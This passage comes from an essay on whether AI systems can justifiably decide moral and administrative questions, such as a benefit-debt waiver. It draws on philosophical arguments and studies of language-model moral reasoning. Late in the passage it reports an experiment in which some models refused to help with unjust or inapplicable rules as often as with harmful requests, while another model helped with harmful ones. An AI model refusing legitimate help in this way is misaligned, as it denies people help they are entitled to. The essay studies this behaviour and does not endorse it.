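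A system that predicts people well could use that skill to exploit them, as a confidence trickster does. Railton addresses this by requiring that the system give intrinsic weight to other people's goals when it compares possible actions. Prediction alone won't produce that weight, so it would have to come from the system's designers or its training. Railton suggests, however, that caring about others and thinking well may be more deeply connected than this implies. People with psychopathy tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. Manipulative people can exploit a community that shares knowledge, but they may be less able to build and sustain one. Railton calls this evidence suggestive, but all of it concerns humans, and a machine with a different design might be clever yet indifferent to others.

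DeVita's argument is stronger when applied to present systems. An official who sends a harsh letter and then meets the claimant at an appeal may write the next one differently. The appeal will usually not change the language model that drafted the letter unless its developers retrain it. The office could feed the results of appeals back into the system. This would supply some of what the official learned from meeting the claimant, but a record that an appeal succeeded leaves out most of it.

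### Judging harms one has never felt

Lina Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, gives a clear version of the argument from feeling. On this argument, a moral agent must grasp moral reasons. We know that torture is wrong because we have felt pain and know how unbearable it can be, and we know that killing is wrong partly because we are conscious and understand what it would be to lose that. A computer that has felt nothing could at most know moral facts superficially. Alrawashdeh says that computers can never be moral agents unless someone builds one that is conscious and has feelings. So the argument excludes only machines that don't feel, and whether a machine could feel is a separate question.

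Alrawashdeh objects only to computers making original decisions, such as setting the rules of a sport, and not to their making derivative ones, such as refereeing. Judges who apply existing law make derivative decisions in this sense. By that standard a machine might be allowed to decide Dunne's waiver, although the line between the two kinds is blurry and applying a rule that depends on the word "unreasonable" requires a lot of original thinking.

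People often judge well about harms they have never suffered. A judge can see that an eviction is cruel without ever having been poor, and a man can recognise that a pregnant colleague has lost her job unfairly. Daniel Vanello reports in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025) that Briana Toole and Lidal Dror defend a general version of this point about oppression. Dror argues that oppression is wrong largely because of objective features of how people are treated, such as inequality or constraints on their freedom, and that anyone can in principle discover these features. He also has a moral motive for this view, since if only the victims could know about a wrong, everyone else would have an excuse for their ignorance.

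Vanello agrees that others have no such excuse, but thinks that being wronged teaches something that nothing else can. A historian may know far more than any one survivor about what led to the Holocaust, but we still wouldn't accept the historian's account in place of the survivor's testimony. Survivors know what it is to make sense of their own lives as people to whom this was done. Vanello thinks the pain of doing so is part of what makes the original act wrong, so someone who lacks this understanding is missing something about the wrong itself, and not just about how it feels.

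If he is right, no machine without feelings can fully understand what the office might do to Dunne. Most officials can't either, since few of them have been pursued for a debt while burying a parent. Vanello doesn't conclude that officials should stop deciding. He thinks people who haven't suffered a wrong have a responsibility to learn about it, which they can do by listening to those who have. A language model has been trained on a great deal of such testimony.

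Defenders of the argument from feeling can reply that the official who reads Dunne's letter brings their own emotional experience to it. A judge who has never been poor has still been frightened, ashamed and bereaved, and can use those experiences to imagine what poverty is like. A machine without feelings has no such experiences to use. This reply is hard to dismiss, and Sliwa's discussion of George Orwell helps to clarify it.

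As Orwell watched a prisoner in Burma step around a puddle on the way to the gallows, he saw, without reasoning his way to it, how wrong it was to cut short a healthy life. Sliwa thinks such experiences improve moral understanding by making people notice things and give them the right weight, as when a woman who has experienced a hostile workplace spots harassment that others miss. But Orwell had this insight while watching someone else face execution, and a public office can check whether a machine's decisions take account of the right things and weigh them properly. Railton argues that a system could model other people's inner states from their behaviour, and give weight to their goals, without reliving what they feel. He compares this to translating a nostalgic line of French verse into English, which a system might do well without feeling nostalgic.

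So feeling may be how people notice that Dunne stopped opening her post, but there may be other ways to notice it. A machine without feelings would certainly not know what it is like to be in her situation. It is much less certain whether a good decision about the £840 needs that knowledge.

### The life behind the words

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) begins with a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam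 seems shallow even if the advice he followed was right.

Sparrow's explanation, which he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, has two parts. First, a person facing a moral dilemma cannot pass the responsibility to an adviser, and any remorse will be about that person's own decision. Second, moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can stand behind their words, but the same sentence may be banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could give their words this weight, no faces or bodies by which we could tell wisdom from glibness, and no capacity for remorse. Sparrow concludes that they cannot be moral "for the foreseeable future", and he struggles to imagine that they ever could be. He suspects that if one had the expressive body and the place in our lives that remorse requires, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.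 The exclusion is therefore close to permanent, but partly because of what he counts as a machine.

Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the example so that Adam has an AI called Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is paralysed, time is short, and nobody else knows him or his father well enough to help. Consulting Hal no longer looks shallow, and Adam remains responsible for what he does. Gogoshin adds that a person might read a message on a tea towel, think it over and rightly take it seriously, without knowing anything about its author. Remorse may be how humans come to care about doing right, but that doesn't rule out detecting what matters and responding to it without remorse.

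Hal helps Adam act on Adam's own values, so the example does little to show that a machine could have moral authority itself. But Sparrow's argument has a different problem in a benefits office. He accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that nobody makes a decision correct just by approving of it. A machine could therefore be right that Dunne should keep the money, and give good reasons, even if it has no moral authority. The waiver also differs from Adam's personal dilemma, because Dunne would object if the result depended on the life history of whoever opened her file. Sparrow's argument is more relevant to whether someone must answer to her for the decision. He concludes that designers or users will be responsible for what the machine does, and thinks this may be a strong reason not to use one when the stakes are high enough.

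### Who gets the kidney

Perhaps a machine could rely on people's moral judgments instead of having moral understanding of its own. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg base their proposal for allocating kidneys on this idea in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), and present the proposal as a way to improve human moral judgment. According to DeVita, they treat medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list as relevant; race, gender and religion as irrelevant; and alcohol abuse and a history of violent crime as controversial.

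The designers then need to know how much each feature counts. In related research that Sinnott-Armstrong contributed to, nearly 300 online respondents saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the kidney, according to The Outline's *Should AI Decide Who Gets a Kidney*. The resulting algorithm favoured young occasional drinkers who had not had cancer and made older and sicker patients wait, though the researchers pointed out that panels of human experts make similar choices.

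To correct for error, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose predicting what people would judge if they were not ignorant, inattentive, confused, overly emotional or biased. They aim to help people apply their own values, and don't regard this as imposing an outside standard because people themselves reject judgments that result from these problems.

DeVita replies that people will still disagree about the weights, and a simple invented example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the system gives each patient a score of

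a × (expected extra years of life) + b × (years on the waiting list).

A kidney allocation score could give weight a to each year of life gained and weight b to each year spent waiting. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited one. Patient B would gain 12 and has waited six. A's score is higher by 8a − 5b, so A gets the kidney only if a/b is greater than 5/8. A gets it if a year of life counts as much as a year of waiting, but B does if a year of waiting counts twice as much. Two people could be fully informed, calm and unbiased and still disagree about that ratio. In a survey about allocating livers, described on a BMJ blog, participants put accuracy, consistency and impartiality ahead of empathy, but the researchers said more work was needed on how to trade off the allocation factors.

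However, a transplant committee has to settle the same ratio, and may do so without noticing. Disagreement about weights shows that the choice is hard for anyone, not that people have knowledge machines lack. DeVita's more damaging reply is that what people judge to be right may not be right, and that designers must also decide whose judgments to use. Sparrow similarly points out that majorities have accepted slavery. Removing each person's confusions would help only if their deepest values were sound. DeVita adds that people choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI, so the survey may not record their ordinary judgments.

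### Moral facts and human sentiment

How serious this objection is depends on what moral facts are. If they don't depend on what anyone feels, and any good enough reasoner can discover them, then humans usually learn about them by living among people and feeling pain, but a machine might learn another way. Someone who believes in such facts could still say that we perceive them through feeling, as we see colours with our eyes. Sliwa compares moral understanding to colour vision, but adds that it isn't tied to any particular sense. If reasoning is enough to discover moral facts, a machine might discover them, but the survey method has a serious problem, because even perfectly corrected human judgments could be false.

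Suppose instead that values are rooted in human sentiment, so that an act is wrong if informed and impartial people would disapprove of it. A machine without sentiments has no values of its own, but it can study ours, as an anthropologist can learn what a community finds shameful without feeling ashamed. The survey method looks much better on this view, because corrected human judgments are what it should measure. DeVita's objection that people's judgments may not be right is much weaker, though he can still ask whose sentiments count.

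A third view is less favorable to machines. On this view, calling the recovery of Dunne's debt wrong simply expresses an attitude against it, so a machine with no attitudes makes no moral judgment when it prints those words. Hills notes that under simple theories of this sort, people also have little reason to trust one another's moral testimony, while more sophisticated ones allow talk of moral truth, so their defenders have to explain why relying on such testimony is odd.

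In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks thinks moral judgments are puzzling because we want them to be true, like beliefs, but they also move us to act, like desires. He thinks their most important feature is that someone who makes them can step back from any goal and ask whether it would be good to pursue it. A system trained to predict human verdicts doesn't do this, and might fix in place the moral views of imperfect people at one time. Still, Sparks sees no reason to think a machine capable of moral judgment is impossible.

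A benefits office can decide Dunne's case without settling which of these theories is true. Under the statute, an official must decide whether recovery would be unreasonable, and one who applies the community's considered standards is doing much of what the law requires. A machine might learn those standards from the outside. But if informed and impartial people are divided over Dunne, even a perfect prediction of their judgments will only show that they disagree.

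## What do tests of language models show about moral competence?

A tester can look for Hills's six abilities, unlike a childhood or a capacity for remorse. The tester can give a language model Dunne's file, ask why full recovery would be wrong, then change the facts and ask again. Researchers have published dozens of experiments on the moral reasoning of language models since 2020. The early results were surprisingly good, later ones were discouraging, and some from 2026 are encouraging again.

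No experiment can prove the third premise, that machines cannot have moral understanding, because a better model may pass next year where the current one fails. Even when a model passes, a critic can reply that it only imitated understanding.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a plan for better tests in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose a model recommends leniency for Dunne because messages that mention a dying mother usually get kind replies. It performs well on her file, but it will be just as lenient with the man who inherited a house. A competent model would account for his ability to pay.

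UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, describes the plan. Haas and her co-authors think competence is probably the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale. Competence in this sense doesn't require feelings or a life among other people, so a machine could have it without satisfying Sparrow or defenders of the argument from feeling.

Moral competence is hard to test for, partly because language models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be copied. Haas and her co-authors want testers to use questions that no model has seen before, designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their questions involves an artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother.

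Another difficulty is that a moral decision can involve many considerations, and context affects which of them count. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. The proposed tests would vary both kinds of detail within the same case. A competent model's answer should respond to the relevant details and ignore the others. Testers need to check for both, because a model that gave the same answer every time would also ignore the irrelevant details.

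Finally, moral views differ between cultures. Haas and her co-authors don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that a global initiative may have to develop tests for particular cultures. Joshua May, one of the co-authors, doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Advice that people prefer

Much of the early optimism came from studies that asked people to rate moral advice. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) adapted Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Participants read moral evaluations of various transgressions, some written by humans and some by a language model. The model failed because participants could tell which evaluations it had written, but they rated its evaluations as better than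 the human ones. The difference was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a language model with an expert ethicist. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) summarise the result as showing that the model can rival the expert "in perceived moral expertise". May says that many ordinary people even prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column.

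Ratings like these measure how good an answer seems to a reader. They do count against the idea that models can produce only crude or obtuse moral talk, since most people can recognise such talk. But a letter to Dunne could be gracious, well organised and wrong, and a rater who hasn't studied her file might not notice. Lazar's overview of his research group's work, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), adds that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway human raters.

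*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveys 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 75 per cent compared these with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or online volunteers. That comparison measures agreement, which is a poor guide to competence where reasonable people disagree, as the two officials do about Dunne. Only 15 per cent of the papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched the standard. About half required the model to justify its verdict. Only three tested whether the model could tell when it needed more information, an ability an official needs when it is unclear whether Dunne forgot to report her earnings or hid them.

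### Finding what matters in a file

Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly that almost every paper gave the model a short scenario with the irrelevant details already removed. An official has to work out for herself which details matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference it makes to remove those details beforehand. They first released the results in 2025, and their six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from that period or earlier.

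In the first experiment, the models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published scenarios. They had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one at each of the five tasks. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score, s, for each source of answers, so that the probability that a rater prefers source i to source j is

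P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

The lay people's answers have a score of 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out relevant features, so a rater would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58 per cent of the time. Three other models also beat the lay people at this task, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people at any of the five tasks.

In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios, removed the morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time 586 raters judged three models significantly worse than the lay people at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, scoring −0.35, which means a rater would prefer its answer only about 41 per cent of the time. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did not differ significantly from the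 lay people. No model differed significantly from them at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

So the difficulty seems to lie in noticing what matters, which is a large part of judgment as this dispute uses the word. Still, the effect is modest and the evidence limited. The researchers used each model's first answer but selected the best of several human ones. This favoured the humans, though it happened in both experiments and so can't explain the change between them. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of raters agreed about which answer was better, but with about nine raters for each comparison, random choices would have produced roughly 64 per cent. The philosophers did no better than the lay people at anything, which may mean either that their training doesn't help or that raters can't recognise when it does. The cases were also mostly dilemmas between individuals,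 and the researchers deliberately left out legal and institutional questions, which public officials have to consider.

In July 2026 much the same team published a more optimistic result. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had a language model write cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, set in private, professional and public life, and kept 1,000. Eight newer models listed the morally relevant features of each case. The researchers then added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an old chat transcript, and asked again. They compared the two lists with software that measures how close texts are in meaning, so they didn't need human raters or another model to judge them. These additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same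 for all eight models.

This measures stability, not correctness. A model that overlooked Dunne's lack of savings in both versions of her file would still get a good score. The researchers rely on earlier studies to show that models pick out the right features when a case is free of noise.

The newer study's test was also easier than the earlier one. The researchers used a dictionary of moral words to select the clearest examples of each moral theme, and the noise they added may have left many of those words in place. In the earlier study, they had removed such language. The newer models can evidently ignore distractions, but they may still miss a feature that isn't described in moral words, such as Dunne's unopened post.

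Lazar, a co-author of both studies, thinks this kind of moral sensitivity "basically seems solved" for short written cases. He acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although one very small model did badly on the noisy cases. He also argues that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. His argument applies to any office that gives a model a caseworker's summary instead of the file.

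### Marking the reasons

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning itself in MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, and a language model checked whether answers met them. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by Lazar's MINT Lab, reports that models averaged 77.5 per cent on the criteria for avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent on those for logical reasoning.

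Zhu and Lazar think the test underestimated the models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written essays, and nobody had measured how well a human essay would score. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers' lists contained. The same models' essays had scored about 70 per cent.

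The models also listed many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model listed and 2,542 that only the philosopher listed. But much of what the models added is advice on how to conduct the analysis, such as presenting both sides fairly or separating facts from assumptions. The two sides were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 points found only by models and 917 only by philosophers. The philosophers more often added effects on someone's career or finances and on institutions or the public, which a benefits office also needs to consider.

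Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should not be tied to one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some of the old criteria may well have been unfair, but more general criteria are also easier to satisfy. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguished between them. A human baseline would help show whether all of these models reason well or the marking has become too lenient.

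Current models know most of the considerations that philosophers would raise about a written dilemma, and this is the finding that has survived the reanalysis. In Hills's terms, they can often identify q as the reason for p. Listing reasons is not the same as weighing them, however, and Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't properly test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. They also say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. A model could list every fact that favours Dunne and then recommend full recovery because most of the letters in its training data did.

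### Answers that change, and answers that should

One way to look for the difference is to check whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that language models had a stronger bias towards inaction in moral decisions than people do, and that their answers could change with the wording of the question. This would be a serious fault in a benefits office. "Should we recover the debt?" and "Should we waive the debt?" pose the same choice, but each makes a different option look like doing nothing.

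Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, selected pleasant, unpleasant and neutral images and short personal stories from psychological datasets, leaving out the emotionally extreme ones. According to Zhu and Lazar, such irrelevant material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The July 2026 study used some of the same stories and found that the features models listed hardly changed. Both results could be true, because the first concerns the models' verdicts and the second concerns the features they identified. A tired official might also list all of Dunne's circumstances correctly and then decide more harshly because the previous file had annoyed him.

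Older experiments found that models' stated values and reasons were also inconsistent. MINT Lab describes a study of 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. Even the best models made the same choice across different wordings only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. In another study, the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments about concrete cases. The figure for humans was also low, at 17 to 38 per cent.

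Another study of more than 50 models found that they cited duties more when they reasoned before answering, and consequences more when they explained an answer afterwards. If that happened in Dunne's case, she might challenge the wrong reasons in her appeal. Many of the models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the same numbers may not hold today.

A model's performance may also depend on the language of the question. MINT Lab reports that GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students on a standard moral reasoning questionnaire in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. In Hindi, two weaker models did no better than chance. In another comparison, models trained mainly in English emphasized personal autonomy more, while models trained in Chinese emphasized family and social cohesion more. A high score in English is therefore weak evidence about how a model would handle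 an asylum interview in another language.

Haas and her co-authors think a good judge must be robust but must also change her answer when a relevant fact changes. Lazar describes an experiment that tested this in newer models. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, and each statement in a series added more of whatever made the option worth choosing. When asked directly, the models put the seven in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, compared with 10 per cent for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

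Lazar warns that these forced choices don't predict what a model would do in practice. But a waiver system with the same fault might correctly rank losing one's home as worse than missing a month's rent, yet be less lenient to the person losing her home when other considerations were involved. It would then fail at Hills's fourth ability, drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

Lazar also reports an experiment by Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and himself (2026), which asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. Helping would harm nobody in these cases, but the experiment also included control cases in which the models should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok, from xAI, helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished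 better between the cases, though they too refused some people they should have helped. Lazar blames the models' training, not a lack of ability. If he is right, developers could correct the fault, but until they do, a system may be able to identify why a rule shouldn't apply and still enforce it.

Lazar concludes that current models can reason well about single written cases, and that the remaining difficulties are making their judgments fit together and getting them to act on them. He co-authored many of the studies described here, including the discouraging ones, and OpenAI has helped fund the work. His willingness to revise his earlier result is reassuring, but most of the optimistic evidence from 2026 comes from one research group. Other groups should try to replicate these results, preferably with real case files.

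### Could any test be enough?

Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985) that testing could never justify letting a machine administer justice. He begins with systems built for a single purpose. Engineers can't test some of these in real conditions because a failure would be intolerable. They can use simulations instead, but a simulation includes only the kinds of fact its designers thought relevant, and the system's designers probably made the same assumptions. In 1960, an American missile-warning system was working as specified when it raised an alert because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the specification had not accounted for.

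Thompson thinks a system needs general intelligence for any complex task that seriously affects people, so that it can see when a normally irrelevant fact matters. But nobody can write a reliable test for responding to the unexpected, because testers can only include situations they have thought of. He thinks a judge also needs to recognise her responsibility and to share enough with the people before her to temper justice with mercy. The only test of this he would trust is whether the system could pass as human in ordinary life.

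Part of this argument is outdated, because Thompson was thinking of systems that could consider only the types of fact their designers had listed, whereas a language model can respond to almost anything someone writes in a file. Passing as human is also a strange standard for a judge, since cruel and corrupt judges meet it. The model in Aharoni's experiment failed to pass as human even though people preferred its answers. But Thompson's point about simulation still applies to recent tests. A thousand cases built from five moral themes can't show how a model would handle a consideration outside those themes.

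Thompson himself observes that human officials don't pass such a test either. When a state appoints a judge or licenses a doctor, it examines their professional knowledge and largely assumes they will notice whatever else matters. If a lack of proof disqualifies machines, it seems to disqualify judges as well.

We know a great deal about how people behave in unfamiliar situations, and a new official is in most respects like other people. But models can fail in ways that this experience doesn't prepare us for. Haas and her co-authors cite research in which models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. We would be alarmed by an official who did that. So it is reasonable to want more evidence about a machine than about a person, but not to demand proof that nobody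 could provide for either.

The office could collect some of that evidence without putting Dunne at risk. For a year, a model could write recommendations on live files while officials decided the same cases without seeing what it wrote. Real claimants' files would include situations that test designers can't think of. The most informative files would be those on which the model and the official disagreed, and someone would have to read each one and judge whether the model or the official was right.

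## Does it matter who decides if the decision is right?

Suppose the office runs that comparison for a year and finds that the model reaches the same decisions as the office's best official would, and that its answers change as hers do when the facts change. The office then lets the model decide on its own, and it cancels half of Dunne's debt. According to the fourth premise, this decision is still unjustified, because the model did not understand why leniency was right.

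Nobody can now object that the decision is inaccurate. Philosophers who think something is still missing have looked for it in the reasons for which someone acts and in what Dunne can expect from the people who have power over her.

### Soldiers who kill only legitimate targets

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make the argument from reasons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the same work on autonomous weapons that contains the argument about codifiability. Here they grant that the weapon chooses its targets well, and compare it with two human soldiers. One is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing but doesn't see another man's death as a reason not to shoot. The other is a racist who hates the people his country is fighting and is glad to have the chance to kill them. The war is just, and both men kill only legitimate targets.

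If only results matter, there is no reason to object to either soldier. Most people would still be uneasy about sending them, and Purves and colleagues think this unease is justified because neither man kills for the reasons that make the killing permissible.

Purves and his co-authors think an autonomous weapon has much the same defect as the sociopath. Some philosophers hold that acting for a reason means acting on suitable beliefs and desires. Others hold that it means taking some fact to count in favour of the act, which requires an attitude towards that fact. Purves and his co-authors argue that a machine has no attitudes of either kind, so even a weapon that hits a legitimate target does not act for the right reason, because it does not act for any reason.

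Armies already contain some sociopaths, because recruiters can't screen them all out. In reply, the paper argues that foreseeing a few such recruits is very different from adopting a national policy of fighting with large numbers of them. It argues that deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy.

Their conclusion is more modest than these comparisons suggest. They say they have found a pro tanto reason against using such a weapon, meaning one that always counts but can be outweighed. It might be outweighed if the machines made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than human soldiers. They accept the odd consequence that their objection applies to a "smart" landmine that chooses its victims but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it, even though the smart mine might spare civilians. They think we have to weigh the objection against the lives saved.

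The same oddity would arise in a benefits office. The objection would not apply to a crude program that waives debts for anyone bereaved within the past six months, because the program makes no choices, but it would apply to a model that also took account of a bereavement seven months ago.

A pro tanto reason is also too weak to support the fourth premise, which says that a decision made without moral understanding *is* unjustified, because it shows only that something always counts against such a decision. That could be enough to justify choosing the official when the official and the machine are equally good and nothing else separates them, but it may not be enough if the machine is better.

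It is also not certain what the unease shows. In real life, a man who sees no reason to avoid killing is dangerous, because the rules may one day permit something cruel or his commander may look away. The example stipulates that he will never shoot the wrong person, but readers may still worry that he will. If that is why they are uneasy, they have less reason to be uneasy about a machine with a proven record. The racist shows most clearly that motives matter, because his motive is bad in itself, whatever he does next. But he is also the soldier least like a machine, because a machine has no hatred.

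### From the battlefield to the benefits office

Purves and colleagues hoped their objections would not count against autonomous technology outside war, though they admitted that this might be unavoidable. Some reasons for caring about a soldier's motives do seem specific to war. A tradition going back to Augustine requires those who fight to have right intention. Hardly anyone is ever permitted to kill, so it also seems important that those who do have the justification in mind.

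Waiving £840 doesn't require that kind of licence. Hills's shopkeeper earns little credit for giving the correct change because someone told him to, but the customer has her money and no complaint. Dunne seems to be in much the same position as the customer.

Detention before trial is closer to war, because the state does something to a person that would normally be a serious wrong. A judge who detains a defendant because she dislikes his accent seems to wrong him, even if a fair judge would also have detained him because of the risk he posed. But the wrong lies in her contempt, which a machine doesn't have. It is harder to fault a judge who works through the same papers correctly and feels nothing.

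A more general reply is that the state acts through rules and offices, so an official's private motives don't matter. This was Weber's ideal, and it has some appeal. If an official waived Dunne's debt only to improve his figures before an appraisal, nobody would think she had to pay after all. Purves and his co-authors reject a similar reply about soldiers. They point out that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she acts on duty. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy, where the motive is no longer merely private.

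This shows that an institution's reasons can matter. But an office can have good reasons for using a machine. It might adopt the model because a year's comparison showed that it waives debts for people who couldn't help the lapse and can't repay. Those are the right reasons, and people hold them, but about claimants in general and not about Dunne. A critic will say this isn't enough, because the office left waivers to judgment so that someone would find the reasons in each file, and the managers who approved the model never opened Dunne's.

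Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Hills co-supervised, sides with the critic. Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviours. The thesis begins with an example of the difference, in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. We can ask whether Tommy did wrong if Tommy is a person, but not if Tommy is a gust of wind. Semler thinks existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally.

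Suppose a flood destroyed the office's records and Dunne's debt with them. She would be £840 better off, but nobody would have treated her justly. An automated waiver differs from the flood because the model would have distinguished her case from that of the man who inherited a house, as the people who chose it intended, while the flood would have wiped out both debts. The waiver falls short if treating Dunne justly requires that someone thought about *her*, but not if it requires only that people set up a process to respond to circumstances like hers and that the process did so.

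### Bearing the weight

The other argument starts from the person receiving the decision. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka writes about decisions between doctors and patients, judges and defendants, and fellow citizens. These decisions usually allow time for thought, and the people involved already have duties to each other. She sets aside weapons and driverless cars, partly because they often leave no time for a person to take over. She thinks a person sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it will mean for that particular life.

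For Susienka, bearing the moral weight of a judgment means endorsing it as one's own and applying it to this person, knowing what it will do to them. A judge who reads out a sentence that software produced, without endorsing it as her own, has only reported it. Susienka distinguishes this problem from the familiar worry that nobody is accountable when a machine makes a mistake, because it exists even when the machine is right. Sending every defendant to the same unbiased AI court wouldn't solve it either, because the court would treat them all alike but no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal.

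She also objects to how machines reach their conclusions: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me." This is a fair complaint about a score that rates Dunne by her postcode. It is less convincing against a language model that reads her letter and takes into account the month when she stopped opening her post. An official who assumes that grieving people forget forms is also judging Dunne by what he knows of others.

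The rest of Susienka's case concerns the people who hand decisions over. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracies begin to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for society. She thinks automation could cause this even if machines gave exactly the answers human judges would give under the present law. Someone who has to apply a law to another person is also forced to ask whether it is a good law. She mentions people who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act, and juries that acquit because they think a law or its penalty is unjust.

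Something similar happens less dramatically in a benefits office. An official who has written to fifty bereaved carers may tell her manager that the £100 earnings limit is too low. A system that applied the limit perfectly might write to the next carer without raising the problem. This argument has the advantage of not requiring any fault in the decision about Dunne. The loss would come later, when people in the office no longer knew how its rules affected anyone.

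The office could prevent some of that loss by having staff read a few hundred automated decisions each year and report what troubled them. It is also unclear how much responsibility ordinary citizens would lose, since most have never decided a waiver and long ago left that to officials. Jury service is one of the few ways they take part in such decisions, so the argument is stronger against an automated jury than against an automated benefits office.

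### A moral right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and cites the philosopher John Tasioulas as an advocate of such a right. She means a moral right, which people could have even if no law gives them human review. She wants public debate to settle which decisions the right covers, and expects it to cover those about our liberty, health and relationships. The decision about Dunne's £840 might not be among them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has doubts about a general right to a human decision.

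A right is usually harder to outweigh than a pro tanto reason, but Susienka makes large concessions. She accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and may sometimes be better than leaving people to wait. She also accepts that someone from a group that human judges have long treated unfairly might prefer a machine, and she doesn't want to stop people having AI judges if they want them. She asks us to admit that something has been lost. On her account, then, a correct automated decision can be justified, although it involves a moral loss.

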